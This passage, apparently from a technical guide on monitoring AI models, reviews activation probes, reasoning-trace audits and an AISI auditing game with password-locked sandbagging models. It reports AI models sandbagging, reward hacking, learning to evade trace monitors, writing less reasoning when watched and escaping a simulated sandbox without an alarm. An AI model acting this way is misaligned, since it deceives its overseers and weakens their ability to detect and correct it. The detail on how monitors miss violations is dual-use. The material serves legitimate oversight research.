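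It is also unclear what the probe detected. A commenter on the post objected that it might be detecting the instruction to sandbag rather than any reasoning about sandbagging. The AISI researcher who replied thought it detected something like lying or wrongness, but agreed that the evidence was not strong. They discussed a test in which the model learns to ignore the instruction and answer honestly. If the probe still fired in that test, this would indicate that it was detecting the instruction.

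Either explanation is a problem for Raphael, because his profile is in the prompt for every reply and his acceptable answers are often wrong. AISI's probe might help a tester find hidden ability, but it was not built to detect when a pupil shows too much ability.

### Probes in production

Companies now use probes as a low-compute first filter before a more compute-intensive review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places them at "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, below a model that reviews flagged activity. Most published error rates come from misuse monitoring, which is fairly similar to enforcing a restriction on a public model but very different from checking a pupil's arithmetic.

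Anthropic tested its system for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If the final decisions were correct, about 99% of the probe's alarms were false. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the whole system used about a fortieth of the computation their earlier language-model classifier needed to check all traffic.

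Google has deployed probes in Gemini. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. It missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. Consulting Flash on the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

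Reflection AI's probe is small, with about 350,000 parameters, but it is not linear because it keeps a running memory of earlier tokens. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7% of the passages and flagged 5.85% of the sessions. Kimi K3 had one attempt at each passage and no special training, whereas the probe was trained on labels that took many model calls to produce.

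The gap was much smaller on isolated requests. The probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and Kimi K3 75.5%, but Kimi K3 flagged about half as many harmless ones as the probe did.

A probe can also catch a violation too late. In 34% of harmful sessions, the probe's first alarm came after the first harmful passage or not at all. Some alarms concern the user's request, so an operator has to look at the reply to know whether the model displayed a restricted skill.

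### New data and training pressure

A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may produce a very different false-positive rate on another. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in an outside coding dataset but 6.93% of those in their own deployment data. The calibration traffic should therefore cover the lessons, subjects and conversation lengths that the monitor will be used on. For Raphael, it should include conversations with teachers who press him on a wrong answer as well as with teachers who accept it.

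Further training can change the activations as well as the replies. Probes did better than text-based methods in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging tests, but the simplest way of using them was not reliable against models trained to hide ability. The misuse figures from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI concern users who try to get past a safeguard, not a model trained to avoid a probe. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether probes work on such a model, particularly when developers use a probe's scores as a training signal. After any further training, a developer should measure the probe's error rates again on newly labelled replies.

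## Auditing reasoning traces

A school that rents a pupil simulator usually can't read the model's activations, but the provider may let it read the reasoning trace. A trace audit is a search of this text for signs that the model broke a rule. The trace may show a method above the intended level that can't be seen from the answer, as when Cecilia answers 8 for 2 + 6 and the trace contains "6, 7, 8". It may also show the model deciding to hold back, as in "I know this, but I'll get it wrong."

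Providers don't always show the full trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two possible reasons: competitors could train their own models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Some customers get a summary instead, which can leave out a line an auditor needs.

### One trace from Raphael

Suppose a teacher asks Raphael for 452 − 138. The correct answer is 314, but Raphael's method gives 326. Here is an invented trace, with an auditor's notes.

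| Part | Text | Auditor's note |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, step 1 | "2 is less than 8, so borrow a ten: 12 − 8 = 4." | Borrows, which Raphael can't do |
| Trace, step 2 | "4 − 3 = 1 and 4 − 1 = 3, so it's 314." | Reaches the correct answer |
| Trace, step 3 | "Raphael can't borrow. He'd do 8 − 2 = 6 and get 326." | Applies the profile correctly |
| Trace, step 4 | "I'll answer 326." | Decides to give a wrong answer |
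| Reply | "I'm writing it down. It's 326." | Fits the profile |

Whether this trace breaks the profile depends on who reads it. If the teacher sees only the reply, the exercise is working as intended, because the model used the correct solution only to work out Raphael's mistake. But if the software displays the trace as Raphael's thoughts, the borrowing in step 1 is knowledge leakage, just as it would be in a reply.

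The verdict would be different for other deployments. In a test of dangerous skills, step 4 would be the most serious finding, because it shows the model sandbagging. For a public model with restricted skills, the reasoning itself would be the problem if users could open the trace, because a refusal in the reply achieves little when the trace contains a working exploit.

An auditor should therefore label the ability shown in the trace separately from whether the reply exceeded the intended level. Otherwise, a monitor trained on the labels will flag good replies from Raphael.

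The borrowing is strong evidence of ability because the model carried it out in the trace. The explanation in step 3 is weaker evidence of why the model answered 326, since a model can write down a reason that had no effect on its answer. A missing step proves even less. If the trace contained only "Raphael gets 326", we couldn't tell whether the model had borrowed.

### What a trace can tell a monitor

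AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how much a trace can contribute. In the paper, X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and Y is the property the monitor looks for. For Raphael, Y could be whether the reply shows borrowing. The paper compares monitors that see different parts of the exchange.

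| Monitor | What it sees | What it can learn about 452 − 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | X | How often the model borrows on such questions |
| Output | X and O | Whether the model answered 314 or 326 |
| Trace | X and Z | Which answer the model seems likely to give |

The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible trace monitor minus that of the best possible prompt-only monitor. Suppose the model answers 314, which should be flagged, on 30% of attempts and 326, which should pass, on the rest. The best prompt-only monitor passes every attempt and is right 70% of the time. If every trace ends with the answer the model then gives, the best trace monitor is always right, so δ is 30 percentage points.

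Anwar and colleagues prove that the uplift has a limit:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X), measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the violation, on average, for someone who already knows the prompt. In the example it is 0.61, using natural logarithms, which gives a limit of 1.1 on the gain in accuracy. This limit is uninformative because accuracy can't rise by more than 1 anyway. The limit is more useful when the trace adds little information. If the conditional mutual information is 0.005, no monitor can gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from reading the trace.

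Accuracy also understates the value of a trace when violations are rare. If the model answered 314 on only 1% of attempts, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. A trace that revealed every violation would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, but it would raise the true-positive rate from zero to 100%.

A trace can help only if it contains some information about the output, but this is not enough:

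I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is everything a monitor can learn about the output from the trace. The first term on the right is the part about the violation, and the last term is the rest. Suppose half of Raphael's traces include a plan to begin with "um", and the reply always follows the plan. A monitor that reads the trace then learns a good deal about the reply. But if the "um" is unrelated to borrowing, all of this information falls in the last term, and the uplift is zero.

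Emmons and colleagues found that tasks hard enough to require written reasoning are easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues consider their own later analysis mixed evidence for this. If a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the trace must contain information about the output, but perhaps not about the property the monitor is meant to detect.

Their account assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. It therefore doesn't cover a profile that forbids borrowing in the trace itself, or Cecilia's case, where the method is the violation and the answer is 8 either way. Under this assumption, a trace would also add nothing to a perfect output monitor. Traces are useful to real monitors because outputs can be hard to judge. For example, a monitor that can't identify a working exploit from its code may still be able to interpret a trace that describes the code as one.

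Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall of real trace monitors to two kinds of error. An information gap means the monitor can't predict the output from the trace. For example, it might not infer from "do it his way" that the answer for Raphael will be 326. Elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the output even if it were given the output. It might predict the answer 314 but not have been told that Raphael can't borrow. Giving the monitor the profile would fix the second problem, much as a more specific instruction improved the monitors in Xu's data-leak test.

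Elicitation error is probably the larger problem at present, because current models have little ability to hide messages in their traces. If a model did write in a private code, the best reader would be a copy of that model, because it would have the same information as the original.

### When the actions already show the violation

Most experiments on trace audits concern agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands. Operators can also read an agent's actions, so the practical question is how much the trace adds. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, 2026) tested agents that tried to complete a secret side task while another model monitored them. When the monitor could read GPT-5's trace as well as its actions, its detection rate rose by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,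 suggests this may be because it had only summaries of Claude's traces and because monitors often caught Claude without them.

*A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) shows why a single average can mislead. The study used command-line coding tasks in which an agent sometimes passes the automatic check without doing the intended work, which is known as a reward hack. The main sample contained 1,095 hacks and 984 honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 77% of the hacks were visible in the actions, as when a command wrote the expected answer straight into a file. One monitor caught the other 23%, or 251 hacks, when it read the reasoning trace, while another missed them when it saw only the actions.

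The researchers then altered the written reasoning to hide the agent's intent but left every command and output unchanged. The table shows the share of hacks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught when it read both the reasoning and the actions.

| Hacks | Original reasoning | Altered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all hacks | 98% | 73% |
| Visible in the actions | 100% | 92% |
| Dependent on the reasoning | 96% | 4% |

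The average understates the damage in the affected cases, because a fall of 92 points in 23% of cases lowers the overall rate by only about 21 points, close to the observed 25. As a control, the researchers reworded some traces without changing their meaning. This lowered the catch rate only from 91% to 85% on 33 of the hacks that depended on reasoning, so editing alone did not cause the larger fall.

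Because the monitors define the vulnerable group, its size ranged from 9.7% to 43.7% of all hacks under other choices of monitor and false-positive rate, but the catch rate always fell by 82 to 94 points. The catch rate did not collapse when the researchers told live agents to cheat on 27 tasks. A monitor calibrated on each model's own honest work caught all 127 resulting hacks, and it still caught 124 after the same kind of alteration, mainly because most of these hacks were visible in the actions.

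For a simulated pupil, the answer "314" is like a hack that shows in the actions, because a program with an answer key can catch it. Cecilia's counting method may be visible only in the trace. If a developer tests a monitor on a mixture of the two, the monitor could score a high average by catching the arithmetic answers while missing nearly every case like Cecilia's. The developer should report a separate detection rate for violations that the reply doesn't reveal.

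Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is likely to be harder to detect than exceeding the intended level. Shiromani and Richter found that 34% of hacks that left out part of the work depended on the reasoning, compared with 9% of those that tampered with something. A sandbagging model also leaves something out, and a missing step looks much the same whether the model skipped it deliberately or didn't know it.

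The researchers told a monitor to distrust the reasoning and judge only whether the commands accomplished the task, but the reasoning still influenced its judgement. Its average suspicion score fell from 0.84 to 0.14 when the reasoning changed, even though the commands were identical. An operator who wants a judgement of the actions alone should remove the trace before the monitor reads the log.

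The study also shows that a threshold has to fit both the monitor and the agent. Shiromani and Richter always set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for honest work, aiming for a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Agent | Monitor | Cut-off (0 to 1) | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.30 | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus | Gemini Flash | 1.0 | 8% |
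| Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | 0.97 | 5.6% |

The actual rates exceeded 5% partly because many runs received the same score. Gemini Flash scored even Claude Opus's honest work near the top of the scale, so a cut-off of 0.30 would have caused many false alarms.

### How training weakens a trace monitor

Monitor gaming is a change in behaviour that lowers a monitor's score without removing the violations the monitor is meant to catch. Training can produce it without any intent on the model's part, whenever a rewarded change happens to make the trace less revealing.

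The most direct cause is rewarding the model for not triggering the monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write programs that passed visible tests while keeping its suspicion score from a trace monitor low. They used hidden tests to identify hacks, programs that only appeared to work. After this training, the monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks, compared with 2.9% of the other programs.

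A developer can cause a similar problem without using a monitor in training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) studied rewards that conflict with the prompt's instructions. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. The others rewarded a judge for favouring Gemini's responses over equally good ones from Claude, and a programmer for passing some but not all tests.

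Across three models, training with the wrong reward produced the unwanted behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for training with the right one. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times too long even though their traces were mainly about staying within the limit.

Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to setting an intended level, because a word limit, like Raphael's profile, is a restriction stated in the prompt. Suppose a developer trains a pupil simulator on ratings from teachers who unconsciously prefer correct answers. The model might learn to discuss Raphael's misconception in its trace but still borrow in its reply. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a reason to check the reply even when the trace follows the profile closely.

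Training a model to reason briefly, which saves computation, can also make its traces less complete or less readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. After 200 training steps, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader test. These losses are small compared with the effect of training against a monitor.

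Training can also make traces more informative. The method in Anwar and colleagues' paper samples n traces and outputs for the same prompt, then rewards each trace according to how much it helps predict its own output:

r = (1 / |o|) × [ln p(o | x, z) − ln(average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

Here |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a five-token reply has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three other traces. The average is 0.3, so the reward is (ln 0.9 − ln 0.3) / 5, or about 0.22. A trace that could have led equally well to any of the replies gets a reward of zero. The calculation uses no monitor and no labelled violations, so the model gets no direct reward for fooling a particular monitor.

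When the researchers applied this training to the model that had learned to evade its monitor, the share of hacks flagged rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. This version also limited how much the outputs following a given trace could change. Without that limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of hacks but flagged 20.1% of the other programs. For the model trained to write briefly, the method recovered 56% of the score lost on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

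Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from examples what the training was really rewarding, then added its description to the prompt during further training. Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. In some traces, the model then stated the problem openly, writing in one of them, "We need to produce buggy solution".

These results make monitorability look less fragile than the failures alone suggest, but catching 37.4% of violations still leaves most undetected. Both methods also require access to the model's training, which a school renting Raphael would not have.

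### Solving problems without writing them out

All of these methods assume that the model writes down the reasoning that matters. The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, including models' need to write down intermediate steps. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

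AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. It measured difficulty by estimating how long each problem would take a student who is strong at competition mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested reached about six minutes at most.

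*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) found that the length of task models can complete without a trace had doubled roughly every year. Going from six minutes to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings, so Astra looks well ahead of that trend. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

A three-digit subtraction is far easier than a 40-minute competition problem. If Raphael's trace for 452 − 138 contains no working, or only a child's working, the model may still be able to borrow, so a short or simple trace is not evidence of low ability. Missing working would be evidence only if the problem were too hard for the model to solve without writing out steps, and a tester would have to find that limit for each new model.

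In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and that the company did not intend this.

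AISI tested this control by telling models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up in traces tens of thousands of words long. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use. It does mean a developer who forbids correct working in Raphael's trace may get a cleaner trace from a model that is just as able to borrow.

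Models may also write differently when the context indicates that they are being monitored. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Traces that look reassuring in testing might therefore not represent those from normal use.

Reading only a model's actions is not a safe substitute for reading its reasoning. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16%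 of them. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

AISI still considers monitors a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm, and most useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Google DeepMind's disclosures are less pessimistic than OpenAI's. Davies and Bearman quote the company as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but that its traces remain "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

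### Which lessons from text statistics carry over

Since a trace is text, a developer could count its words or calculate its readability grade. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, but length itself may not be the reason. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the monitor caught 3.9% of hacks when an evasive model was rewarded simply for writing more, compared with 37.4% when another method made traces of about the same length more informative.

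Trace monitors share some limits with text statistics. Neither can use evidence that the text doesn't contain, and Xu's limit on reading a single output also applies to a trace that the monitor reads as part of that output. Both need recalibrating for each new model, and both can stop working if training changes how a model writes without changing what it can do.

The analogy fails because a trace monitor can respond to meaning. Rewording a text can completely change its readability score, but Shiromani and Richter's monitor caught nearly as many hacks after a rewording that kept the meaning. A trace monitor can also detect a decision to hold back, which word and syllable counts can't measure.

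Understanding a trace takes more computation, since a language model has to read it and it may be far longer than the reply. For Raphael, an operator can start with an answer key and read the trace only when more than one method could have produced the answer. Even then, the trace may not help. If Cecilia's trace for 2 + 6 contains only "8", the auditor can't tell how the model got the correct answer.

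## A blinded test with models that hide their strength

A model whose answers and reasoning traces look weak may be weak, or it may be hiding its strength. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published the results of an auditing game at AISI that tested how well auditors can tell the difference. One team built models, some of which sandbagged. Another team tried to identify which ones did, without knowing how the first team had made them. The game is the main evidence on how these methods perform when skilled people are trying to defeat them.

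### The models and the rules

The red team built five models and chose the tasks for testing them. Two of the models sandbagged, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking puzzles. Both had a password lock, so the red team could unlock them to prove that they were hiding ability. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task.

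The other three models were harmless, but each was odd in some way. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, and the red team gave Oak the same habits. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that passed on their input unchanged, so it looked like a larger model but did the same calculations as the original.

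The blue team knew that Llama 3.1 8B itself was harmless and could use it as a reference model. The team could not compare the five suspects with one another or try to work out which public models they came from. In phase one, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told the team how it had done in phase one before phase two began.

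To win, the blue team had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model no more than 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence behind each correct accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

### The verdicts

The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
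| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly without training access and two with it. Calling all five harmless without testing them would have been right for three. After phase one, the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

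These figures reflect the rules of the test as well as the team's beliefs. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its suspicions to reach the 90% needed to win, and the two figures of 49% are just under the 50% limit. The correct verdict on Oak was also partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak's answers to general reasoning questions (92%), where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its answers to hacking puzzles (75%), where it was.

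### Reading transcripts

The blue team read transcripts by hand and used language models to search them for suspicious mistakes, but found nothing suspicious in Cedar's. A strong model can resemble a weak one closely enough that reading its transcripts doesn't reveal the difference.

One question listed a couch, four chairs and several musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. The reference model answered 6 and Cedar answered 8. With its password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. All three replies were numbered lists followed by a total, so sentence length and vocabulary would be of little use in identifying which model could count the instruments correctly.

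Cedar's scores gave little away either.

| Task | Cedar | Cedar with password | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 75% | 90% | 61% |
| Programming | 44% | 48% | 39% |
| Hacking puzzles | 31% | 58% | 21% |
| Graduate-level science | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 97% |

On the first four tasks, Cedar scored 5 to 14 points above the reference model, as a slightly better model might. Tic-tac-toe was the exception, but the red team had chosen that task because the reference model was surprisingly good at it, which would make harmless models look suspicious by comparison. The tactic worked with Maple, a harmless model that scored only 5% at tic-tac-toe and that the blue team gave a 90% probability of sandbagging on the task.

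Yew is the most instructive false positive. It differed from the reference model only in size, but the blue team became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew looked like a larger model, so the team expected more from it and mistook ordinary weakness for sandbagging. Yew solved 18% of the hacking puzzles and the reference model solved 21%, a difference of two or three puzzles out of 78. The team still put the probability that Yew was sandbagging on these puzzles at 90%. A real auditor could have checked whether Yew was a copy of a known model, but the rules of the game did not allow this.

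Automated readers made similar mistakes. One treated Baobab's 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign of a deliberately inconspicuous score, because it was so close to 50%. It also cited nonsensical sums, such as "33.9 - 105.7 = 33.9". In the red team's own figures, Baobab scored 55% on these questions, against 42% for the model it came from.

Reading transcripts had worked better in an earlier trial game, where the harmless models had no odd habits added. The blue team caught a sandbagger called Tarun because some of its mistakes looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. But counting suspicious passages without reading them would have been misleading, because the search tool returned 73 hits for Davor, an unmodified model, by far the most for any model in that game.

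Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found that model-based monitors also confuse weakness with sandbagging. The correlation between a correct answer and the monitor's suspicion score was −0.66, so a monitor like this would tend to flag any honest model that is bad at the task. They also tested a detector trained on deceptive and honest text. It had learned to recognise models, so it caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed different models but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging answers came from the same model.

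### Simple statistics on sandbagging models

The blue team relied on readers rather than word counts, but later studies have tested whether simple statistics can detect sandbagging. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, when told to sandbag on a multiple-choice test, chose option E or F 58% of the time. A program that only counts answer letters could detect this, but a more sophisticated model could imitate both a normal score and a normal spread of answers.

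The text audit in the study by Soopal and colleagues measured each reply's length and hedging phrases, and checked whether it contained a number and an answer that a program could extract. The audit's AUC on maths word problems fell from 0.978 to 0.560 when the researchers retrained the model to evade it. The retrained model was still hiding its ability, because its accuracy dropped by 40 points or more whenever the prompt contained a marker announcing an audit. The evasion worked in seven of eight repeat training runs.

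The audit also had an advantage because it compared replies with and without the exact marker that triggered the sandbagging. An outside tester would not know that marker.

### Changing the prompt

In phase one, the blue team based most of its verdicts on attempts to raise the models' scores with different prompts. The team used worked examples and 16 other prompts, expecting sandbaggers to gain more than harmless models. Some prompts, such as Bible verses and instructions to do badly, should not have helped a harmless model.

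Oak gained the most, including 8 points on the hacking puzzles, but Cedar gained less than Yew and the reference model. Harmless models often improved as much with irrelevant prompts. Each model also responded to different prompts, so the reference model's gains were a poor guide to what was normal. Asking the models to incriminate themselves did not help, because the sandbaggers did so no more often than the harmless models.

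*Same Question, Different Lies* uses a newer method that compares a model's answers to several paraphrases of the same question, on the theory that real weakness is stable across paraphrases while deliberate underperformance varies. Lin and colleagues report that the method detected 67% of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5%. Soopal and colleagues call it the strongest current detector that needs only a model's outputs, but they did not test it against a model that had adapted to it.

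The theory might not apply to Cedar. Taylor and colleagues think their training may have given the models reflexes rather than a strategy, and a model that fails by reflex could fail as consistently as a weak one.

### Probes and double negatives

The blue team also used the kind of deception probe that had worked well in AISI's earlier experiments. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were lower when they gave it the password. The probes had therefore correctly identified Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the results.

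The team had some reason for doubt. Baobab's double negatives set off the probe, as when it wrote "Assuming there's not going to be no double-negative errors" before accepting an answer. The team could see that this phrasing was causing the high scores but couldn't remove its effect to see what remained. Maple's scores also looked high compared with a small set of ordinary chats, but that difference disappeared when the team later used a larger, more varied set.

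Oak had the same habits as Baobab, but its probe failed differently. The probe's scores did not rise even when the blue team told Oak to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored them. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, write that they still don't understand why the scores didn't rise. The red team was not allowed to train its models against the probes, so these failures came only from habits it guessed would confuse the probes.

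Soopal and colleagues later trained a probe to separate a sandbagging model from the original model, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models because it had learned to detect fine-tuning. That can't fully explain the result for Cedar, whose scores fell with the password even though its weights stayed the same. When the researchers used a harmless fine-tuned model for comparison instead of the original, the probe worked within one training run but met their standard on only one of five new runs.

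*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal something. Detectors that read activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% when a prompt told the original models to lie, but only 50% to 65% on the trained models. A language model that read the reasoning traces scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose traces revealed the hidden belief.

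Cooney and colleagues also question whether earlier trained models were lying. A model may have learned to give a false answer without representing it as false, in which case a deception probe would have no deception to detect. They also found that Llama 3.3 70B, which the red team used to make both Cedar and Oak, introspects unreliably.

### Training on one correct answer

In phase two, the blue team trained models on a single transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a task correctly. The team trained on the transcript many times and kept the version of the model that improved most. Cedar improved so much on several tasks that the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

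The team ran out of time before it could repeat this training with Oak on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which would probably have exposed it. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept it under suspicion, and the reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning questions. The selection method may have contributed, because the best of many noisy scores is likely to beat the starting score even if training has no effect. Tic-tac-toe was not a useful test because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by copying the demonstrated moves.

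For Oak, the demonstration also had to come from the right task. Training it on other tasks barely raised its hacking score, whereas training Cedar on a science question raised its score by 17 points on the hacking puzzles and 41 points at tic-tac-toe. A tester who doesn't know which ability a model is hiding may therefore train it on the wrong task and conclude that it is harmless.

After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model hold back. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the normal score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it elsewhere. That difference was too small and inconsistent to show which models were sandbagging.

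Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and removing it is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it to do its best and measure the result, whether or not it was sandbagging before. Detection still matters, according to the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

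Two follow-up studies extend the results on removal. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* found that fine-tuning on examples combined with reinforcement learning reliably restored hidden ability, even when the supervisor could not fully check the answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* adds that the tasks were short and that the method works only if the model cannot tell training from normal use.

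Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restored hidden ability without training by editing the activations at a single layer. This worked in 28 of 33 runs on three small models but failed on another, more thorough type of lock. They calculated the edit from 40 questions that each model had processed both honestly and while sandbagging. An auditor in the blue team's position would not have had the data from honest processing.

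### How far the game generalises

Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging directly into their models. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might have to reason about when to underperform, and an auditor could catch it by reading its reasoning trace. It might also resist being trained to do better. The test could therefore have been harder or easier than a real audit. A model called Willow, which was more likely to represent itself as deliberately sandbagging, was not ready in time.

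Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, and every task had a clear correct answer. The sample is also far too small to estimate error rates. The red team designed the harmless models to look like sandbaggers, but even if they had been chosen at random, wrongly flagging all three would be consistent with a true false-positive rate as low as about 30%.

### Hidden ability and ability above a limit

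The blue team was looking for ability that the models did not show, whereas over-competence appears in the output. If the correct answer to the instruments question had been above Cedar's intended level, anyone with an answer key could have flagged "11". The blue team's poor results therefore don't predict how often a monitor for over-competence would miss a violation.

A model can exceed its intended level while still sounding like a weaker model. Cedar's transcripts read like those of a weaker model, but it answered 75% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 61% for the reference model. If Cedar's intended level had been the reference model's score, Cedar would have exceeded it without sounding any different. Comparing scores on about 170 questions per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

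Cedar's ability to make a weaker model's mistakes would be an achievement in a pupil simulator. If a developer claims that unlearning removed a simulator's ability to borrow, training the simulator on a correct demonstration could help test that claim. If one worked example brings the ability back, unlearning may only have suppressed it. But the simulator may also have learned it from the example, so the developer should give the same example to a model that never knew how to borrow.

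Similar false positives are a risk for any monitor of a simulated child. Real children use odd phrasing and repeat methods that have already failed, and a good simulator will do the same. If Raphael said "I don't got no tens left", a deception probe might flag the double negative, even though nothing in the sentence is above his level.

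## Setting thresholds and handling false alarms

Suppose a public model sends a million replies, and 1,000 of them exceed its intended level. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 900 real alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. Most are false, even though the monitor is fairly accurate, because acceptable replies outnumber violations by 999 to 1.

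The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, depends on the base rate b as well as on the monitor's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The table applies the same monitor to other base rates, including the two estimated earlier for the ETS pupils.

| Base rate | Example | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
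| 9.5% | ETS pupils, if 130 of 200 conversations had violations | 90% |
| 1.9% | ETS pupils, if 130 of 1,000 conversations had violations | 64% |
| 0.1% | The public model above | 8% |
| 0.01% | A public model with 100 violations per million replies | 0.9% |

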